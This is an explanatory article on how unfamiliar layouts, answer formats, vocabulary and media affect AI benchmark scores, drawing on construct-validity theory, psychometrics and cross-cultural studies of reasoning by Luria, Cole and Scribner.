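# Testing AI Systems with Unfamiliar Question Formats and Vocabulary: When Answers Count as Evidence of Ability

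## What makes a test question unfamiliar to an AI system?

Researchers compare AI systems mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark usually yields one percentage per system. Most of the systems tested are language models, which are trained to predict text piece by piece and answer questions by continuing the text they receive. A language model can get a benchmark question wrong because it lacks the knowledge or skill being tested, or because the layout, the required form of the answer, the vocabulary or the medium is unfamiliar to it. The percentage is the same in either case. Telling the two causes apart requires some understanding of how the models are built and what form a question is in when it reaches them.

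### How a model learns to continue text

A program called a tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed list. Engineers build this list from strings that occur often in a large sample of text. A common modern word usually takes one token, and a rare or oddly spelled one takes several. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this across the whole training text.

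The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of this process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion more with many long documents. This produced a base model, which can continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. The developers then trained it on examples of good replies, on pairs of better and worse replies, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, such as those a program can verify. From the same base they made an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests directly, and a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers.

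These models respond differently to the same question. A base model given a bare question may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. An instruction-tuned model will normally try to answer. A reasoning model will too, but it needs room to write out its reasoning. These categories overlap in practice. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the second stage of base training, so even their base model was trained on many questions with answers attached.

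### What reaches the model

The whole text given to the model is the prompt. For a multiple-choice benchmark it might look like this:

```
The following is a multiple choice question about chemistry.

Which gas turns limewater milky?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer:
```

Evaluators often put a few solved questions before the test question, making a few-shot prompt. For a base model, the solved questions serve as instructions, since a text in which five questions each end in a letter most naturally continues with a letter. For an instruction-tuned model, the software usually puts the whole prompt in a chat template, with markers that show where the user's text ends and the reply should begin.

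There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice question. In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), for a prompt $x$ and possible answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, the software takes the answer with the highest $\log P(a_i \mid x)$. The answers can be the letters or the full wording of the options. In one variant, which *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) calls cloze scoring, each prompt shows only one option, without the alternatives. In the other method, the model writes a reply and software finds the answer in it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes log-likelihood scoring as more common for models still in pretraining and matching written answers as standard afterwards.

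Mixing the conventions can sharply lower a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the open model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The model scored between 75.2% and 77.2% with three sensible set-ups. A fourth set-up wrapped the question in a chat template and then read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, where the model did not reliably produce a letter. With that set-up it scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The equivalent gap was 12.6 points on a Llama model and 1.6 on a Mistral model, so there is no standard correction.

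### Four kinds of unfamiliarity

A question can be unfamiliar because its layout or instructions have changed, even when its content is the same. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five solved examples before each MMLU question and changed only their order. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Verma tested only five orderings on one model, so the result shows that a swing this large can happen, but not how large the swing typically is.

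**The form of the answer.** A test may require a number after four hash marks, or a letter inside a box. A model that correctly answers "so she has eighteen dollars left" may still score zero. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case. On one task of 1,000 questions, the scoring software could read only two of the model Gemma-4's answers, both of which were correct.

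A test question can be unfamiliar because of its words or symbols. A seventeenth-century Italian book prints *questo* ("this") as *queſto*, with the old long s, and *vive* ("lives") as *viue*. These spellings are rare in modern training text, though the meaning is unchanged. Researchers have also trained models only on old text, and modern words are unfamiliar to those models.

The medium of a question can make it unfamiliar. Many models accept images, so an evaluator can show them a picture of a question instead of its text. In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemma4-31B's score fell from 76.1% to 66.0%, and Gemini-3.6-Flash's fell from 82.0% to 77.8%.

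To test whether models were misreading the picture, Lau and colleagues had four smaller models each transcribe the image and then work from their own transcripts. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% from text, 70.9% from the image and 76.4% from the transcript. It could read the problems and solve them, but scored about five points lower when it had to do both at once. The same paper reports that 92% of the model's wrong answers followed a correct reading, but this is weaker evidence, because the model read 484 of the 500 images correctly and would have got many of those problems wrong as text too. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, since models given images wrote much shorter replies and skipped their step-by-step working. The gap also depends on the picture, and in *VISTA-Bench* (2026) larger or more standard type nearly closed it.

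### Measuring how unfamiliar a text is

The simplest measure of unfamiliarity is the token count. If an old spelling takes more tokens than the modern one, the tokeniser has no single token for it, which usually means the spelling was rare in the text used to build the tokeniser's vocabulary.

A more direct measure is surprisal, defined as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text:

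$$S(x) = -\log_2 P(x)$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns the single token *questo* a probability of 1/4. Its surprisal is 2 bits. Now suppose the tokeniser splits the old spelling, *queſto*, into *que*, *ſ* and *to*, and the model assigns these probabilities of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/2, each given the preceding text. The probability of the whole word is their product, 1/128, so its surprisal is 7 bits (2 + 4 + 1), 3.5 times that of *questo*.

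Papers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. The modern word has a perplexity of 4 and the old one about 5, a much smaller difference, because averaging spreads the old word's surprisal over more tokens. Perplexity therefore tends to understate the difficulty of text that splits into many tokens.

In *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, Levchenko applied both measures to 732 sentences from five Italian books printed between 1610 and 1689, each paired with a modernised version. The old sentences took 27.5% more tokens. Replacing the long s with an ordinary one removed about 79% of that excess. The tokeniser's vocabulary includes the long s but few longer fragments containing it, because the character is so rare in modern text, so words with a long s are split into more tokens. The old sentences' perplexity, measured on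 the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, was on average 2.42 times that of the modern versions.

A token count is a poor stand-in for surprisal. Eighteenth-century Russian books took 25% to 36% more tokens than their modernised versions, depending on the tokeniser, but their perplexity was only 1.25 times as high. Among the Italian books, an academic preface of 1687 and a set of portraits of 1689 had nearly the same excess of tokens, but their perplexity ratios were 3.22 and 1.81. Levchenko attributes the difference to vocabulary, syntax and genre. Modernising only the long s in the 1687 text made it slightly *more* surprising, perhaps because the text then looked modern but didn't read that way.

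Some of the seventeenth-century figure of 2.42 may well be an artefact of the comparison. A language model wrote the modern versions, which a person then checked, and model-written prose may be unusually easy for another model to predict. Alessandro Manzoni's nineteenth-century novel *I promessi sposi* needs almost no extra tokens, yet it came out at 1.70 against its own model-written modernisation.

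When Levchenko introduced each old sentence with a line naming its language and century, perplexity fell by 58% on average. The language and century may explain only part of the drop, because almost any sensible opening makes a short sentence easier to predict, and the paper reports no run with an irrelevant opening line. High surprisal also does not mean that the model failed to understand. The same small model's internal representations of the old and modern sentences were very similar (0.94 on a scale where 1 is identical in direction). This suggests some understanding, but nobody asked the model any questions about the texts. Surprisal measures how unexpected a wording is to the model, and what the model can do with that wording has to be tested separately.

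### The steps from question to score

In the 1970s the Australian educator M. Anne Newman addressed a version of this problem in children. She proposed that a pupil solving a written mathematics problem reads the words, comprehends them, transforms them into a mathematical operation, carries it out, and writes the answer, in that order. Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, used interviews to identify the step at which 206 pupils in Malaysia and Australia made their errors. Only 3% of the Malaysian errors and 14% of the Australian ones arose in carrying out the operation, while comprehension and transformation together accounted for 71% and 56%. Choosing the right operation could arguably count as either reading or mathematics, so the tester partly decides where understanding the question ends and mathematical ability begins.

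To be marked correct, a language model must understand the question, have the ability to answer it, and give an answer that the scorer recognises. Verma showed how much the last step matters by marking one frozen set of Qwen3-8B's replies to 1,319 school-level word problems with three different rules for finding the final answer. The scores were 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The loosest rule gave the lowest score because it picked up numbers from the middle of the working. Length limits also affect scores. On the same problems, accuracy was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per reply and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. With the model's reasoning mode switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the working used up the entire allowance and accuracy was 8.4%.

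Losses at each step multiply. Suppose a system understands 0.7 of the questions, can solve 0.9 of those it has understood, and puts 0.8 of its solutions in a form the scorer recognises:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.504$$

Out of 1,000 questions, the system understands 700, solves 630 and gets credit for 504. Its benchmark score is about 50%, although its ability, measured as the share of understood questions it solves, is 0.9. Of the 496 lost marks, 300 were for questions it didn't understand, 126 were for correct answers in a form the benchmark didn't accept, and 70 were for questions it understood but didn't solve.

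The arithmetic assumes that a right answer needs all three steps. Psychometricians call such models non-compensatory. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) explains that multiplying the probabilities means strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. The arithmetic also ignores lucky guesses. If the questions have four options and the system guesses on the 370 it did not solve, it gets about 92 of them right, and with 0.8 of all answers readable its score rises to 0.58. Models of pupils' answers often include terms for guessing. The model in *Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) has a guessing parameter for right answers without the required skills and a slipping parameter for wrong answers despite them.

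Each figure must also be conditional on the steps before it. Psychometricians treat problems solved in stages this way. In the sequential model described in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020), the difficulty of a step applies only to those who completed all the earlier ones. An evaluator who takes the three figures from three separate tests assumes that the steps are independent. The 0.9 also applies only to the 700 questions the system understood. If the other 300 are harder, and it could solve only half of them in plain wording, its ability over the whole test is 0.78.

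Finally, the product counts an unreadable answer as wrong, which not every benchmark does. Gemma-4's two right answers in 1,000 score 0.2% under that rule, but they scored 100% under the benchmark's own rule, which ignored unreadable answers. A model's share of readable answers can also vary between tests. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching scorer failed to read 5.2% of a three-billion-parameter Llama model's replies on an easy science test and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU.

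An evaluator cannot work out the success rate at each step from a score of 0.504 alone. A system that understands 0.9 of the questions and can solve 0.7 of those, with the same 0.8 for form, gets the same score. To tell the two systems apart, an evaluator has to measure some of the steps separately. The last step is the easiest to measure, and *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, publishes each accuracy figure with the share of answers its software could read.

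## What makes a test score evidence of an ability?

In psychology, a construct is the ability or trait that a tester wants to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge of chemistry. Nobody can observe a construct directly, the way they can measure a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. There are three main accounts of what that evidence has to be, and their requirements differ when a test comes in an unfamiliar form.

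### A place in a network of relations

Most psychological traits have no perfect measure against which to check a new test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed defining a construct by its relations to other things. A theory of anxiety might predict that anxious students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, and that their friends rate them as tense. Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of laws a nomological network. The tester uses the network to predict how scores should relate to other measurements, then collects data to test the predictions. Scores should correlate with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and less with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity).

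Suppose an evaluator rewrites chemistry questions in an invented notation and gives them to many models. On the network account, the scores measure chemistry if they correlate with the same models' scores on ordinary chemistry tests, and correlate less strongly with their scores on history questions in the invented notation. If the correlation with history is higher, the test mostly measures skill with the notation.

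Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how changing a test's form can correct a theory. An imaginary tester tries seven small tests of intelligence and finds that only the four involving words, numbers and general information correlate with one another. The tester concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a block-arranging task, with instructions given in mime, correlates strongly with those four. This result, which only a test without words could have produced, casts doubt on the purely verbal theory.

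They also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If most errors on a test of mathematical competence come from misreading the questions, a low score mostly reflects misreading rather than weak mathematics. Newman studied this by interviewing schoolchildren. Coaching provides another check. If it improves pupils' test scores but not their school work, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, if practice with the invented notation raises a model's score on that test but on no other chemistry test, the notation was affecting the score.

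A tester can sometimes put rough limits on how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, Cronbach and Meehl tentatively take 36% as the lower limit. The share that comes from creativity then lies between 36% and 84%. An evaluator could set similar limits for a test in an unfamiliar format by correlating its scores with those from a test of format handling alone, such as copying supplied answers into the required layout.

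When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed, and the data alone don't show which. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) advises language model researchers to suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

### An argument from score to use

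Samuel Messick, in work from 1989 onwards, and later Michael Kane shifted attention to the conclusions people draw from scores. They treat validity as a property of an interpretation or use of a score, and the tester has to justify every step of the argument for it. The argument goes from the answers to a score, then to performance on similar questions, then to performance outside the test, and usually ends in a decision.

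The same test score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. For example, a hospital might test a model with medical questions and require every answer in a rigid computer code. The model might often identify the right diagnosis but get the code wrong. Those failures would be a good reason to reject the model if the hospital's software will read the answers, but not if doctors will.

Messick named two general threats to validity. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the construct, such as the computer code in a test of medical knowledge. Construct under-representation occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. A planning test that uses only one well-known block puzzle under-represents planning because it includes no unfamiliar problems.

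Removing one fault can introduce the other. An evaluator who puts every question into the format that models handle best removes irrelevant variance, but may also remove part of the ability. Whether it does depends on how the evaluator defines the construct. For example, if "planning" includes working out a plan from an unfamiliar description, the test should include such descriptions.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn this reasoning into a procedure for AI evaluation. The evaluator first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. The evaluator then states the claim explicitly and assesses whether the evidence supports it. Their example is a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. An evaluator might claim that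 the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The second claim needs much more evidence because it goes much further beyond what was measured.

The Olympiad example concerns a success, but the framework applies equally to failures. The claim that a model fails chemistry questions in a particular notation needs little support beyond the score, while the claim that it does not know chemistry needs evidence that the notation was not the obstacle. Salaudeen and colleagues also point out that a measurement too weak for a broad claim may still support a narrower one, so an evaluator need not discard results from a test in an unfamiliar format.

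Freiesleben objects that the Messick and Kane account gives little help in defining a construct such as reasoning. Its questions about use and consequences also make it hard to say where validity is finally established. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl described. Testers can therefore combine the two accounts, using the network to define the ability and the argument to connect a particular score to a particular decision.

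### A cause of the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They therefore say researchers should study how the attribute affects the answers instead of relying on correlations with other attributes.

Under this account, a test in a strange form can still be valid, as long as differences in ability still affect the scores. If no model can read the invented notation, every model scores zero regardless of its knowledge of chemistry, and the test is invalid. If most models can read it with some difficulty, the test is noisier than a plainly worded one, but knowledge of chemistry still affects the scores.

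The causal account has a particular advantage with language models, because nearly all their scores correlate. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks that ranged from logic to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after controlling for model size. Larger models probably know more chemistry and read strange notations better, so a test of notation alone could correlate well with chemistry scores. An evaluator who looked only at correlations would then mistake it for a chemistry test.

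Freiesleben rejects the causal account for language models because of its first condition. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as a reasoner would. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning in general. A strict follower of Borsboom might reply that nobody should then claim to measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because people find talk of reasoning useful for predicting what a model will do. He prefers the network account, which gives "reasoning" a definite meaning without requiring that anything inside the model correspond to it.

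This is a good objection to broad constructs, but it matters less when measuring the effect of a question's form. An evaluator can change only the notation of a chemistry question and compare the scores. The comparison shows whether the notation affects the score, whatever reasoning or knowledge the model has.

### How much one answer should count

An evaluator also needs to know how far a single answer should change an opinion about a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system with the ability fails an unfamiliar item 60% of the time, and a system without it fails 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the system lacks the ability after a failure:

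$$\frac{P(\text{lacks} \mid \text{fails})}{P(\text{has} \mid \text{fails})} = \frac{P(\text{lacks})}{P(\text{has})} \times \frac{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{lacks})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{has})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which here is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. An evaluator who began with even odds should now put the chance that the ability is missing at about 61%, which is too low to support a firm conclusion. If a system that has the ability fails a familiar item only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1, and the chance rises to about 90%.

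A model can often answer familiar questions without the ability they are meant to test. It may remember the answer from its training text, or notice that three of the four options are implausible. In the table, a system without the ability passes such a question 30% of the time.

| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an unfamiliar item | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.6 to 1 for absence |
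| Fails a familiar item with no shortcut | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 to 1 for absence |
| Passes an unfamiliar item | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 to 1 for presence |
| Passes a familiar item with a shortcut | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 to 1 for presence |

A success on the unfamiliar item is much better evidence than a success on the familiar item with a shortcut, even though a system with the ability passes the unfamiliar item less than half the time. The advantage comes entirely from blocking the shortcut. A familiar item with no shortcut would be better still, since the probability of success on it is 0.90 with the ability and 0.05 without it, a ratio of 18 to 1. Unfamiliarity by itself only makes a result less informative, but it is useful when there is no simpler way to stop a system from guessing or remembering.

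Asking more questions in the same unfamiliar notation can add little evidence, because the results are not independent. If ten failures were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 99 to 1. But suppose that 59% of systems with the ability cannot read the notation and do no better than systems without the ability, while the other 41% read it easily and fail only 10% of the time. The failure rate for able systems is still 60%. After ten failures in a row, the evaluator can rule out an able system that reads the notation, but not one that can't. The ratio is only about 1.7 to 1, so the last nine questions added almost nothing. Asking the same ten questions in several different forms would be more informative.

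The calculation treats an ability as something a system either has or lacks, when most abilities come in degrees. Kearns uses a standard curve from item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models answers to single questions:

$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the probability of a right answer from a test-taker with ability $\theta$, $\beta$ is the question's difficulty, and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly. The discrimination, $\alpha$, determines how steeply $p(\theta)$ rises with ability. A strange format may make a question harder, which raises $\beta$. It may also reduce $\alpha$, so that strong and weak systems do almost equally badly and a failure is weak evidence of low ability. An evaluator can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the results of systems whose ability other tests have already established.

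### What benchmark designers do

Most benchmark papers give readers little of this information. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 found 2,189, only 14 of them from 2018 and 2019. A language model screened these for relevance, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

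The reviewers found that 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity. Only 35.2% compared their results with results from other benchmarks of similar abilities, which is the most basic check that the network account requires. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

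Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) relied at least in part on exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the stored one. Structured answer formats such as JSON, a notation for exchanging data between programs, appeared in 21.1%, and 8.6% accepted only structured answers. Bean and colleagues regard producing these formats as a task in itself. They advise designers to test a model's skill with the format separately, to let it try again after a formatting error, and to check that the scoring software reads answers correctly.

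Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. Its creators attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and solving the problems also takes arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each skill contributes. They also suggest letting a model answer with a mathematical expression for software to evaluate, so that a multiplication error would not count as a failure of reasoning.

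The percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Whether a definition is "contested" is also partly a matter of opinion. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, some of which are widely used. The share requiring JSON depends less on judgement than the other percentages do, and it is enough to show that skill with formats affects scores on many published benchmarks.

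### Separating ability from error with statistics

With scores from enough models on enough tests, a statistician can try to estimate abilities and errors together. The usual tool is the latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

The list $x$ holds one model's scores on all the tests, and $f$ holds its levels of a few unobserved abilities. The table $L$ shows how strongly each test depends on each ability. The errors, $e$, contain whatever is peculiar to each test, including odd instructions or a difficult answer format. Kearns contrasts this with principal component analysis, a common way of summarising benchmark scores that leaves out $e$. Without an error term, the effects of one test's format get included in the estimates of ability.

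Kearns's own version adds the logarithm of each model's size as an influence on its abilities, and relates ability to score with a curve like the one above instead of a straight line. He fitted it to the public leaderboard scores of the 4,395 models. A conventional factor model had produced one dominant factor, which rose with model size and accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the tests. The new version produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%, and a third that accounted for 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning with some feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps.

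He concludes that the single general factor was largely a stand-in for size. But his other results suggest that the curve accounted for most of the change, because a version with the curve but without size split the variation almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did improve the measures of fit that penalise a model for complexity.

Kearns also left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict scores on it. His average error on the highest-scoring models was 1.16, against 1.47 for the method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.64$). About 70% of the difference came from one task, on reasoning about the order of events. So there is no firm evidence yet that allowing for test-specific error gives better predictions.

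Such a model also cannot separate an ability from the effects of a format that every task shares. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice, and the software scored them by the log-likelihood of the option letters. The error term can absorb a quirk of one task, but a difficulty with choosing letters would affect all 19 and look like part of an ability. More data of the same kind would not help. To address this problem, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure several abilities, each by several methods. If chemistry and history were both tested with multiple-choice questions and written answers, the statistician could see whether scores correlate more strongly within a subject or within a format.

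### Tests made for people

Many benchmarks borrow from tests for humans. Bean and colleagues found human exams and other existing sources in 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The evidence that these exams are valid comes from human test-takers, and it applies to language models only if the exams work the same way for both.

Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. If $X$ is a test score, $\theta$ the ability and $g$ the group to which a test-taker belongs, it requires that

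$$P(X \mid \theta, g) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

For a test score to be evidence of an ability, two test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they come from. The groups can still have different average scores, since one group may have more of the ability. The condition fails if a person who understands a topic passes a question 90% of the time while a model that understands it equally well passes 40% of the time because of the layout. It also fails if the model has seen the question before and passes without understanding the topic. Psychologists developed the methods for checking this condition largely to compare groups of people, including people from different cultures.

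A usual first check is whether a test has the same structure in both groups, meaning that the same questions depend on the same abilities. Kearns describes how Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of human cognitive abilities, to the benchmark scores of 591 language models. They could not get an acceptable fit, and settled on one general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. This is only weak evidence against applying the human structure to models, because Ilić and Gignac assigned benchmarks to human abilities from descriptions of the tasks, and some of those assignments may have been wrong.

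*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect invariance to fail. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and a good set of questions catches most of them. A language model might misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every exam question correctly without having the concept, which the paper calls Potemkin understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts and then use them, for instance by recognising or writing examples. Models often defined a concept correctly and then failed to apply it.

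The argument is that a system without the concept passes more often than a person without it would. Suppose people and models with the concept pass a question 90% of the time, while people without it pass 5% of the time and models without it pass 30% of the time. A correct answer then favours understanding by 18 to 1 in a person but by only 3 to 1 in a model. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model that fails to apply a definition may lack something else the task requires. Writing a line that rhymes, for example, takes knowledge of how words sound as well as of what a rhyme is, and a model receives text as tokens.

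Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) state their recommendation in their paper's title, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Kearns is sympathetic to that view, and argues that researchers should build their theory of model abilities from data on models, because models, unlike people, have scaling laws and training sets that might contain the test. Freiesleben accepts that a published intelligence test may measure a model's memory of the answers, and that many conditions of validity depend on who takes the test. But he would start from human theories of ability and revise them when they don't fit the data. People who hear that a model can "reason" will assume the word means what it does for humans, so using it for a test of something else would mislead them.

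Whether a test score is evidence of an ability seems to depend on what the evaluator claims it shows. A bar exam can show how well a model answers bar exam questions, and for that claim it does not matter that the exam was written for people. To claim that the model reasons like a lawyer, an evaluator would need evidence of invariance, meaning that the exam measures the same ability in models as in people. A new test made for AI would also need to be validated before it could support a claim about reasoning. Gathering this evidence should be easier with models than with people because, as Freiesleben notes, psychologists struggle to give the same participants tests of many constructs, while an evaluator can run one model on as many benchmarks as the budget allows.

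## What did tests of people and animals show about unfamiliar questions?

Before language models existed, psychologists faced the problem of unfamiliar questions mostly when they tested people who had never been to school. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria took a team to villages and nomad camps in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. The government was collectivising the farms there and opening schools, so he could compare illiterate peasants with neighbours who had a year or two of schooling or had begun to manage a collective farm.

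Luria expected strange questions from strangers to make people suspicious. He writes in *The Making of Mind* that his team used no standard tests. They started with long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, then gradually introduced their problems as something like the riddles that villagers already knew.

### Logic problems in Central Asia and Liberia

One of Luria's problems was a syllogism, in which two statements imply a conclusion. He told people that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. A 37-year-old villager replied that he had seen a black bear but never any other kind. When Luria pressed him, he said that only someone who had been there could answer. A young Uzbek who was listening then said that, going by Luria's words, the bears must be white.

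Villagers did somewhat better with a problem about cotton, a crop they grew. Some refused at first to say whether cotton could grow in cold, damp England, but after a long discussion they agreed that it could not, based on what Luria had told them. People with a little schooling answered both kinds of problem immediately.

Luria concluded that the illiterate villagers reasoned well about matters they knew, but had not learned to use syllogisms to draw conclusions from words alone. They distrusted statements outside their own experience and did not treat them as general rules, so they took the problem as three unrelated sentences. When he asked people to repeat a syllogism about gold and rust, some turned all the statements into questions.

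The bear dialogue only partly supports this. The villager held that people can't speak about what they haven't seen, and concluded that he couldn't say because he hadn't seen the bears. That is a valid deduction from a general premise, though the premise was his own and not Luria's. Luria also reported dialogues without counts, so a reader can't tell how common each kind of answer was.

Michael Cole, Sylvia Scribner and their colleagues later gave similar problems to the Kpelle, a rice-farming people in Liberia, and counted the correct answers. Cole and Scribner (1974) report in *Culture and Thought* that traditional adults answered 33% of the problems correctly, mostly for the wrong reasons, while high school students answered 90% correctly. Children who had never been to school answered like the traditional adults, while those who had reached the third grade were closer to the high school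 students.

Scribner then asked people to repeat the problem after they had answered, and again after a slow rereading, to check which problem they were solving. One problem stated that the chief's brother had given someone either a goat or a chicken, and that he had not given a goat. One respondent left out the second statement both times, although the answer depends on it. His reply, "I know he gave it to him", was close to a guess. Cole and Scribner argue that a tester has to find out how a person understood a problem before drawing conclusions about their reasoning. They also caution that what people repeat may differ from the problem they tried to solve.

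Their colleague John Gay put a logic problem into a folk tale. Two suitors ask for a man's daughter and threaten to kill him if he refuses them both. Flumo says the father must take money and sickness, and Yakpalo says he must take money or sickness. The father does better with Yakpalo, because "or" lets him take the money alone. Gay wrote versions with different gifts and connecting words. He gave them to three groups of Kpelle, one of them high school students, and to 36 American college students.

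All the groups had the same percentage of wrong answers. The Americans had more right answers because Gay scored about a fifth of the Kpelle answers as neither right nor wrong. Nearly all of these came when both gifts were bad, and one person said he would rather die than accept either suitor. If Gay had marked such answers as errors, the Kpelle would have appeared to reason worse than the Americans.

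Luria thought that schooling and collective work produced a new form of thinking. Cole and Scribner thought that schooling changes how people take the question, so that they stay within the terms the experimenter sets. Both accounts predict that schooled people will do better on syllogisms. The folk tale result favours Cole and Scribner, because people without schooling handled "and" and "or" as accurately as college students when the problem came as a story, but it tested only a narrow piece of logic. Cole and Scribner found no evidence of a separate "primitive" logic, but they thought that a positive account of how traditional people reason would need new methods.

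### Sorting tasks

The psychologist Patricia Greenfield retells the best-known Kpelle result, on sorting, in *You Can't Take It With You* (1997), an article on testing across cultures. Researchers laid out 20 objects that divided evenly into foods, implements, food containers and clothing. Participants kept putting a knife with a potato, because the knife cuts the potato, and often explained that a wise man would do it that way. When the exasperated researchers asked how a fool would do it, participants sorted the objects into four categories of five. This is an anecdote without numbers, but it shows that those participants could sort by category and had understood the original instruction as asking for something else.

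Scribner's sorting study was more systematic. She asked people to sort 25 familiar objects into groups of at least three, and repeated the task until they made the same groups twice in a row. High school students sorted almost entirely by category, and unschooled villagers who had cash jobs or lived near a road mostly did too. Farmers from a village at least five hours' walk from the road sorted by category much less, though the categories still influenced their groups.

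The differences were larger when Scribner asked people to explain how they had grouped the objects. Of the remote villagers, 70% gave reasons that had nothing to do with the objects, such as "I like them this way". Roadside villagers who had sorted by category often failed to name the category. A tester who marked only the explanations would have missed that they could sort this way.

Results also depended on the test materials. In a study that Cole and Scribner describe, Mano rice farmers in Liberia were worse than schoolchildren at finding a second way to sort cards printed with triangles and squares. Given bowls of rice that differed in size, polish and type of grain, the farmers did about as well as the schoolchildren had done with the cards. They could have improved because they knew rice or because the bowls were real objects instead of pictures. Using pictures instead of objects can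 affect results even when the items shown are the same. Scottish schoolchildren sorted photographs of toys into finer groups than Zambian schoolchildren did, but both sorted the toys themselves equally finely.

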